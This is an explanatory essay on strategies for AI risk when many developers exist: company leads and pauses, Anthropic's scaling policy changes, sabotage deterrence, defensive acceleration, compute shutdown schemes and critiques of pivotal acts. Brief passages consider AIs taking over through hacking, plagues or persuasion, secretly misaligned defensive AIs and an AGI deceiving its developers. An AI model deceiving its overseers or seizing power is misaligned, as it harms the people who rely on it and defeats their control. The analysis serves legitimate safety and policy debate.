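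Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the second race makes up for the first. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. Amodei replies that setting an example works better from the front. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

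### What a lead is for

A developer that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on safety without falling behind. Amodei thinks this time is worth far more now than it was in 2023, when models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone. Slowing down to study them then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

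But slowing down uses up a lead. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single American company therefore can't use much of its country's lead over China to slow down, since another American company would overtake it first. The companies would have to slow down together, and Amodei wants democratic governments to help them do so.

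Even the national lead may be too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, so his fallback is also to keep the lead. Nobody has aligned an AGI yet, so neither Amodei's year or two nor Lifland's many years is based on a measurement.

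Anthropic also values a lead for the influence it brings. Its *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. The company also expects safety talks with China to go best while America has a large advantage. It thinks stricter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a closer race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

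To show why it matters who leads, Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence of weaker protection against misuse, but it is much less informative about whether Chinese developers would be worse at aligning an AGI.

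The claim about bargaining is the most doubtful. A country that is far behind has more to gain from a deal, but it may refuse one that would keep it behind permanently.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei set out the national version, which he called an "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips and develops powerful AI quickly.
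2. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
3. It uses its AI to achieve military superiority.
4. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support.
5. The remaining adversaries become isolated, and eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to go on competing with a stronger opponent.

Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The strategy needs both the threat and the offer, because an adversary could decline the offer and carry on if it did not face superior military power, and would have strong reason to resist if it were offered nothing.

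Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a similar but more urgent plan that June in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that superintelligence would soon follow. A lead of a year or two might then bring a military advantage like the one America and its allies had over Iraq in 1991. His first demand was much better security at the AI companies, because China could otherwise steal their models and methods and wipe out the lead at once. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development in a national project by 2027 or 2028.

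Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly for safety. He argued that a country only two months ahead would have no time to stop and fix a problem, while one with a longer lead could spend some of it on extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. He also thought that once the democracies were clearly going to win, they could offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in exchange for an agreement to limit the spread of superintelligence.

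The two plans differ mainly in who is in charge. Amodei imagined a growing coalition and did not call for the government to take over the companies. Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to lead, alongside close allies. In November 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Two years later private companies still lead the work, and Anthropic has just sold shares to the public.

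Both plans rely on states acting over several years, mostly through familiar means such as trade controls, alliances and armies, so neither is a pivotal act in the sense of one AI stopping all other projects. Countries can choose whether to join the coalition, and voters can remove the governments that lead it. An adversary consents only in the sense of accepting the better of two bad options. Still, the result could look similar to that of a pivotal act, since the coalition would be strong enough to decide who may build advanced AI.

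The main objection to seeking a lasting lead is that adversaries would anticipate it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States came close to an overwhelming advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage.

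*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races may lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds. War becomes more likely because nobody can count AI abilities the way they count missiles, so each side may misjudge its chances. A state might also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. Some experts believe countermeasures would keep the submarines safe, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) suggests that fear of a shared catastrophe wouldn't necessarily slow either side down.

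Supporters reply that holding back would be worse, because it would leave the democracies either in a close race, with all its pressure to cut corners, or behind an authoritarian government. The democracies can also be somewhat cautious without losing their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules under discussion would reduce that advantage by perhaps 1 or 2%.

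This is a good reply to people who oppose safety rules because of China, but it doesn't address the danger of war. The entente is most fragile before its lead becomes decisive, when an adversary can see what is coming and can still prevent it. Amodei's recent proposals are milder on this point. In his September essay he wanted democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments on safety while keeping the export controls. Anthropic now also avoids calling the competition a race, on the grounds that there may be no point at which one side has won for good.

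### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based their own plan on how an adversary would react. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one country tries to build superintelligence first, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it early, because it could dominate them if it succeeds and they may all die if it loses control of the AI.

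They also have the means. They could start by spying on the project, then have hackers or insiders quietly spoil its training runs. If this failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. A government that expects this response has little to gain from trying. The three authors called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed to some extent. To make it more stable, they recommended that governments make clear what they would respond to and how, and build large data centres far from cities. They also wanted countries to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to go on competing in ordinary ways.

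This kind of deterrence doesn't require AGI, aligned or not. It also has no single winner, because each great power can block the others' attempts. But it preserves the status quo only as long as everyone believes the threats, and it doesn't end the acute risk period.

| Plan | Who acts | Means | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | The first developer with an aligned AGI | The AGI stops all unsafe projects | Nobody outside the project has to agree |
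| Race to the top | A leading company | Example, published methods, competition for staff and customers | Rivals choose whether to follow |
| Entente | A coalition of democracies | Chip controls, military superiority, shared benefits | Members join freely; adversaries give in under pressure |
| *Situational Awareness* | The US government and close allies | A national project, secrecy, a later offer to rivals | American voters, indirectly; rivals give in under pressure |
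| Deterrence by sabotage | Any state that feels threatened | Spying, hacking, finally bombs | None from the target, but no state can decide alone |

Deterrence works only if a government can tell when a rival has gone too far. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but AI improves a little at a time, mostly in companies that also sell chatbots. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports the evaluation group METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. China would have grounds to attack an ordinary American business if it treated that speedup as a bid for dominance, but it might act too late if it waited for a clearer sign.

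Hendrycks and his co-authors expected spies to supply much of the missing information, and a state doesn't need certainty to begin with small, deniable acts of sabotage. The largest data centres are also easy to find, as satellite studies of the Chinese and American sites have shown. The threat is therefore believable against a huge training run, but less so against a better algorithm that needs fewer chips. Small acts of sabotage can also escalate when neither side knows what the other will tolerate.

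### Promises to stop alone

A company can also hold back, and for more than two years Anthropic promised to do so under certain conditions. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the necessary safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

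Anthropic dropped the general promise in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research centre GovAI called the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic explained that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. By the time a laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable intelligence agencies.

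Its central reason, however, was the many-developers problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

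It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

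Neither promise applies when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless. The argument is about this situation, which is also the most likely one because the leading companies are a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would decide that at the time.

Its competitors had already made similar allowances. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted OpenAI's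 view that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. The criticism has force because Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause that lapses when pausing becomes hard gives competitors little reason to make a similar one. But keeping the promise might have done little good if Anthropic is right that others would have carried on. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning from June that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

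Then in November Anthropic did hold back, though no promise required it to. It delayed training its next model until at least January and paused the general release of new frontier models. It moved staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

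These steps show that a leading company can slow down a little by itself, even in the month it goes public. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones in early December, so the company could lose much of its lead if the delay also postpones the model's release. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Dave Karpf asked whether the public should leave such decisions to the industry at all, and in particular to the company that was winning. Anthropic chose how long to wait and can change its mind, so no one, including its competitors, can count on the delay lasting.

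## The case for defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration aims to make the world so hard to harm that a careless developer's failure does only limited damage. Unlike pivotal acts, coalitions of democracies and threats of sabotage, it doesn't try to control who builds dangerous AI. Nobody would have to find and stop every dangerous project, because the same defences would protect people against all of them.

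In the earlier example, ten projects with a 5% risk each gave a total risk of 40%, and removing the risk from one of them entirely only lowered the total to 37%. Defences that contain half of all failures would reduce it to 22%, and containing nine out of ten would reduce it to 5%. But with a hundred projects, containing nine out of ten failures still leaves a total risk of 39%, so defences have to keep improving as dangerous AI spreads.

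### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Defensive acceleration builds on differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He thought people probably couldn't prevent technologies with large commercial potential from being developed, but could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

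Suppose a way to make new vaccines within weeks arrives in 2030, and an easy way to make new viruses arrives in 2035. The world then has five years to prepare. If the way to make viruses arrives first, the world has five years of danger, although by 2035 it has the same technologies either way. For this reason, Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before biological weapons. He argued that once many people share a secret or a technology, it is extremely hard to stop it from spreading.

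Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He acknowledged its dangers, but thought people would have to face them eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with the other risks. In 2014 he published a book about the dangers of superintelligence. It is evidently hard to decide whether a technology is one to speed up or one to slow down, and AI may be both.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They noted that a technology can reduce a risk by making a dangerous technology safer, by defending against it or by replacing it. A better alignment method would make AI safer, secure software would defend against it, and a simple tool that does the job of an autonomous agent would replace the agent.

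### Why defence and decentralisation belong together

The best-known version today is Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* partly in response to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. He agreed with much of it, arguing that technology has greatly lengthened people's lives and that even a decade's delay does great harm. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit wouldn't find the right direction by themselves. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

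Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", though the "d" can stand for any one of the four terms. The aim is to shift the offence-defence balance towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. This balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it.

Buterin argues that these goals support each other. Switzerland can leave much of its power to cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. People on the open steppes of Eurasia, where attacking was easy, had far less chance of living freely. When defence is difficult, people fight constantly or submit to whoever offers protection. Anyone who values democracy therefore has a political reason to want better defences, as well as a medical or military one.

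Buterin also described what happens without each part of the idea. Decentralisation without defence leaves everybody exposed to attack, and eventually a strong protector may take over for good. Centralised defence fails if the centre is the source of the danger. Defence without acceleration means giving up the benefits of progress and letting cheaters get ahead. He thought limits such as those on nuclear weapons could work for a while, but not forever.

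### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into four areas. The first is physical defence. In *My techno-optimism*, he considered sturdy infrastructure even more underrated than missile defence. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains, so tools that let people live without distant suppliers could save many lives. He also praised the satellite internet service Starlink for keeping Ukraine connected. But a single company owns Starlink, so it fits the defensive part of d/acc much better than the decentralised part.

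Biological defence includes far-ultraviolet lamps that destroy germs in the air, air filters, cheap tests, and vaccines that any suitable laboratory can make. Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. People's pocket air testers receive an update to recognise it, and about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together with filters already in most buildings, this is enough to end the outbreak within two months, without compulsion.

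Invented but plausible numbers show how such measures combine. If each infected person would normally infect three others, air filtering that halves this brings the number down to 1.5. If 60% of people also follow the advice, and each of them passes on 60% fewer infections, it falls to 0.96. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone. But if the number started at four instead of three, the same measures would only reduce it to 1.28, and the virus would keep spreading. Someone designing a virus can aim for the higher figure, so defences that are good enough for natural diseases may fail against artificial ones.

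For computer security, Buterin recommends trusted chips, which keep part of a phone secure even after someone has hacked the rest, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else. For example, someone could use a digital passport to prove their citizenship without showing which citizen they are, so a website could keep out fake accounts without collecting names. As evidence that good security is possible, he pointed out that hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency had mostly remained unstolen for over a decade, although anyone who broke into the owners' wallets could have taken it anonymously. But thieves did not have today's AI during that decade.

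He uses the term "info defence" for cases where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is, as they often do about misleading claims. His example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X. It selects notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, rather than simply the most popular ones, so one side can't easily use it to silence the other.

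Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world, each corresponding to one of his areas of defence: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. The list is a sensible start, but defences such as air filters and secure phones would not stop an AI from gaining power without attacking anyone. Companies and armies might gradually hand over their decisions to it because it makes better ones.

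### Who should hold the power?

In 2023, Buterin complained that many plans to save the world depend on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it well. OpenAI's small board had just dismissed Sam Altman without properly explaining why, then backed down when the staff threatened to leave. Buterin's main practical objection to a pivotal act was that people didn't seem to trust any institution with enough power to carry one out.

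Buterin had some evidence for this from nine small polls on social media, in which he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolize advanced AI for ten years or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose to wait in all nine polls, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, and in seven of them by at least two to one. The respondents were people who saw his posts, so they may well have been more suspicious of central power than the general public.

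Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, applied the same objection to careful AI companies. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten had defended what he called Plan C. In Buterin's summary, companies that care about alignment race as far ahead as they can and pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They then use their lead to make one AI safe and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin considers this functionally the same as a crude plan for national dominance, because in both cases people who are sure they are good race to get a powerful technology first.

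Buterin based his criticism on one of Alexander's own essays, which distinguished symmetric from asymmetric weapons. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric ones, such as honest debate, favour whoever is right. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of the asymmetric ideal. The technologies he prefers are similarly asymmetric. A better air filter, for example, protects people whoever owns it and is almost useless as a weapon.

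EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises Buterin's alternative as public access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He thinks open-weight models could reduce the advantage of closed companies and give more people defensive tools. But the two halves of d/acc can conflict. An AI that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them, and an open-weight release makes it available to both groups.

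Buterin's other statements from 2026 are about the relationship between people and AI. In February, ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reported his criticism of an AI agent meant to earn money, improve itself and copy itself without human help. He wanted people to choose the direction of progress instead of speeding it up further. A May interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), introduces "sanctuary technology", which is meant to keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

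### If there isn't enough time

Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that his plan might take half a century, while AGI could be three years away. In *d/acc* he called this the most compelling objection to his first essay and proposed two measures that could provide more time.

The milder proposal is legal liability for damage that AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide how to use an AI, and their fear of lawsuits would encourage companies to build tools that do what people ask. But many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so companies that develop AI or provide it as a service should be liable too. He also suggested holding people responsible if an AI takes over their equipment. A hospital or laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its computers before an attack.

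Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst cases, because after human extinction nobody would be left to order compensation or pay it. Buterin also acknowledged that liability doesn't cover armies, which he considered the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence.

If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, and he described one way to do it.

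1. Manufacturers build a special chip into all industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three digital signatures every week, each from a different major international body. At least one of these bodies must have no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every device, so the bodies can't authorise one country's hardware without authorising everybody's.
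4. If the bodies agree that AI has become too dangerous, or if any of them refuses to sign, all the hardware stops.

The third step is clever because it makes secret exemptions for armies or favoured companies much harder. Buterin contrasts the scheme with Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for America to gain a decisive advantage and then dictate limits to China. If somebody has to limit computing power, Buterin would rather the limits apply equally to everyone.

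The plan has some practical problems. The new chips would not affect hardware already in use, so governments would have to start years before the crisis or replace most existing machines. A total shutdown would also stop most of the AIs that were searching for software flaws or designing vaccines. And a single body could halt the world's AI industry by refusing to sign, whether or not it had good reasons. The scheme concentrates less power than one country's dominance would, but it is still much more centralized than defensive tools such as a pocket air tester.

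Buterin considers both measures temporary. He expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, so the world would have to use the extra time to build lasting defences. He guesses that a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

### When no defence exists

Bostrom had a similar worry but reached a very different conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one day somebody might draw a black ball, a technology that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

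Nuclear bombs require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have made them from glass, metal and an electric current. Among billions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city, and no police force could have watched every kitchen. Fortifying a city doesn't help much against a cheap weapon that can level it.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, states have no effective way to resolve serious disagreements with each other, and people have very diverse motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half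 of global economic output for over a decade.

Bostrom thought stronger policing could deal with dangerous individuals, and stronger global governance with dangerous states. In his extreme example, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gave the deliberately sinister name "freedom tag". Computers look for suspicious behaviour and alert human officers. He presented this as a hypothesis and recognised that such a system could help a tyrant stay in power.

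Buterin quotes the freedom tag as an example of what he wants to avoid. He argues that the people in charge can be the source of the danger, and points to the Covid pandemic. Government-funded research may have started it, though this is disputed, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Total surveillance would make such mistakes much harder to correct.

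This is a strong argument against trusting a central authority, but it doesn't show that a decentralised defence exists for every threat. Bostrom's argument requires only one technology without an adequate defence, while Buterin's requires defences to be possible, or at least possible in time, against every technology that could destroy civilisation. If AGI is a black ball, d/acc would have to be combined with strict limits on AI. If it isn't, the surveillance would do terrible harm for very little benefit.

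### AIs that defend people from other AIs

Buterin doubts that ordinary defences could withstand a superintelligence. In 2023 he predicted that somebody would eventually build one unless a world government monitored every small group with a few chips. He also predicted that people operating tools by hand couldn't compete with it. His long-term answer was to combine people with AI, starting with closer cooperation and later using brain-computer interfaces. He also considered a balance of power between many AIs, but thought one would probably pull ahead.

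Other writers propose using aligned AIs for defence. Holden Karnofsky, one of the sceptics who questioned Yudkowsky in 2013, included this idea in his 2022 essay *Racing through a minefield*. The essay compares AI developers to groups crossing a minefield, where an explosion under any group harms everybody. A careful group therefore has to watch its own steps and help the others avoid the mines. Karnofsky called part of this help "defensive deployment", which means putting safe AIs to work quickly so that less careful developers' AIs can do less harm.

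The careful developer could run many copies of its AI on different defensive jobs, so that an unaligned AI that escaped would face many capable opponents. Some copies would look for flaws in important software and help repair them before a hostile AI could use them. Others would search sewage and hospital data for traces of new pathogens and help design vaccines. A third group would watch for signs of rogue AIs, such as stolen computing power, unexplained payments or unauthorised copies of a model.

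Defensive acceleration is an answer to Yudkowsky's sponge, the AI that is safe but does nothing about other people's AI. It differs from a pivotal act because defenders have to keep dangerous projects from causing a disaster rather than stop them all, and many companies and governments can share the work.

A version of defensive acceleration has already begun in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early use of its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis, after Anthropic discovered that the model could hack as well as a nation state. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated in July, defenders have roughly that long to repair the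 flaws before anyone can download an AI that finds them.

The plan's biggest assumption is that the defending AIs are aligned. If they are secretly misaligned, their makers have given them access to the world's most important computers and asked them to look for weaknesses. Buterin is more cautious and wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

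Defenders can sometimes use an AI's work without trusting the AI. In formal verification, for example, an AI may find a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a much simpler program, such as the kernel of the Lean proof assistant, can check that proof. An unaligned AI couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker, although people would still have to make sure the specification was right. Nobody has a comparably simple way to check whether an AI that watches for rogue systems has reported everything it saw.

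Using AIs to watch for dangerous projects also brings back a milder form of Bostrom's problem. The AIs need information about who is using computing power and for what, and somebody has to decide what they may look at.

### Paying for defence

Defences are often hard to sell. Cleaner air in a school also protects the pupils' grandparents, who have paid nothing for it. Buterin also points out that d/acc tries to avoid central points of control, which many companies make their money from.

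Some of the first money for defensive acceleration came from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Buterin received a large amount of it in 2021, and it turned out to be worth a fortune. According to *My techno-optimism*, it paid for two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to India's Covid emergency and later supported medical research there. Balvi funds work on far-ultraviolet light, air quality, vaccines, rapid tests and the early detection of epidemics, and insists that its projects be open source.

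Buterin has also helped to develop ways for large groups to decide what to fund. One of these, quadratic funding, adds up the square roots of all donations to a project and squares the result. A project gets $100 if one person gives $100, but $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, with the difference coming from a common fund. The organisers reduce the payments if the fund is too small. Quadratic funding rewards projects that help many people a little, but it also favours those that are good at attracting attention. In Buterin's newer proposal, "deep funding", jurors compare pairs of projects and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others.

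Start-ups are another option. In a 2024 interview with Buterin, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advertised a defensive acceleration programme run by the investor Entrepreneur First. Participants received 12 weeks of living expenses while they looked for co-founders and ideas. Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in their company, then spent another 12 weeks helping them raise money in London or San Francisco.

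This may work for security software or medical tests that customers will buy. It is less likely to pay for protection that nobody owns, and investors may prefer to keep the technology secret. Buterin noted in 2025 that the leading projects in most areas of d/acc, including vaccines, were proprietary. The programmes' budgets are also tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable, and so far they have accelerated defence less than they aim to.

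### Resilience without superintelligence

People who don't expect superintelligence can also want better defences. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they reject both the view that things can stay as they are and the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

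Kapoor and Narayanan think that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They think this leaves time to reform institutions, and in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explained why they prefer this to keeping AI in a few hands. They expected limits on AI's spread to be hard to enforce, and thought a world that relied on such limits would be badly prepared if they failed. They also thought many of the best defences lie outside the AI. For example, a model that writes an email often can't tell whether the email is part of a fraud, but the recipient's email filter and bank can still stop the fraud.

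The easiest argument for defensive acceleration to accept is probably that its recommendations don't depend on when AGI arrives. Hospitals with secure computers and good plans for an epidemic are better off whether the next attack comes from a superintelligence or a criminal, and even if no attack comes. Defence also helps when many developers are building AI, since a bank that can withstand fraud is protected no matter whose AI wrote the fraudulent email.

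However, slow institutions delay the defences as well as AI's benefits and some of its harms. A hospital may need years to approve and install new software, while a criminal can download a model and use it the same day.

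## The case against planning to stop rivals by force

Andrew Critch objects to pivotal acts, but he accepts that somebody may have to stop the projects building dangerous AI if defences aren't ready when it arrives. In two posts from April and June 2022, he argued that AI developers shouldn't be the ones who plan to do this, because such a plan would cause harm long before anyone could carry it out.

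### The missing step

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch attacks an argument he had heard from dozens of people.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other projects' hardware, such as tiny machines that attack GPUs.

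Critch agrees that AGI is this dangerous and that one safe project doesn't remove the danger from the others. He would only change "the group allows" to "the world allows". Governments and other companies can also refuse to allow a dangerous project, so the decision needn't fall to whoever builds the first AGI.

He rejects the conclusion because a developer with an AGI doesn't have to use it to shut down everyone else. Before the developer is able to do that, it will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential, neutral outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders can then help to regulate AI. The argument works only if the developer has to do everything itself, and none of the argument's steps shows that it does.

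Critch met people who said a company should melt all the chip factories. Some were joking, though it was often hard to tell, but at least a dozen stood by the idea when he pressed them. They said developers should use force because otherwise nobody would stop the other projects. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to agree.

One commenter thought Critch had conceded too much by accepting the second step. The commenter argued that a leading project with a safe AI could distribute vaccines, deter attacks and help others settle conflicts, so the world might survive a few unsafe AIs. The commenter later admitted that this idea has a major weakness, because less careful projects might overtake the safe one while it spends time and money on safety.

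### Harm from the plan itself

Critch calls a shutdown forcible if it violates other people's property or the norms of public communication, or threatens to. For example, a developer might hack its competitors and delete their data, or send tiny robots to break their chips without hurting anyone. It might also use mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down legally, or show them what its AGI can do and tell them to stop "or else".

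Any of these would be risky. Destroying other people's hardware is frightening even when humans do it, and an AGI that does it, or only recommends it, might be deceiving its developers. But most of Critch's objections are about the years before the act, and would apply even if the developer never built an AGI.

A company with such a plan needs employees who will accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Those employees will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, which will become reluctant to work with them. As the company grows, its employees will start to distrust each other, because a new colleague who questions the plan might be about to betray it. In his second post, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to worry about these employees too, since someone willing to break into a competitor's computers for the greater good might also steal a copy of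 the company's AGI. And if the team did get a powerful AI, the team would feel pressure to act quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut it down.

Critch also expects the plan to make competitors more desperate and less careful. If they think the winner will close everyone else down, they have to win to keep any say over the future or to try their own ideas about safety. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people.

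Critch thinks a company couldn't avoid this by keeping its plan secret, because employees who leave would give it away. Suppose 15 people who know the plan leave every year, and each has a 5% chance of telling a competitor. The chance that a competitor hears of it within a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, and within three years it is 90%.

These are all predictions, since no leading developer had openly adopted such a plan. The early history of OpenAI gives them some support. Its founders worried that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and that suspicion helped to justify a rival project even though DeepMind had announced no such plan.

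Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends heavily on how likely the plan is to work. In the example of ten projects, making one perfectly safe left a total risk of 37%. If this project has a 10% chance of shutting down the other nine in time, the total falls to 33%. But if fear of the plan raises each rival's risk from 5% to 5.7%, the benefit disappears. With a 50% chance of success, each rival's risk would have to rise to about 14% to cancel the benefit. Critch's objection is therefore strongest against plans that probably won't work, and by 2022 Yudkowsky had very little hope that anyone would manage a pivotal act.

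### Who should be able to shut down the hardware?

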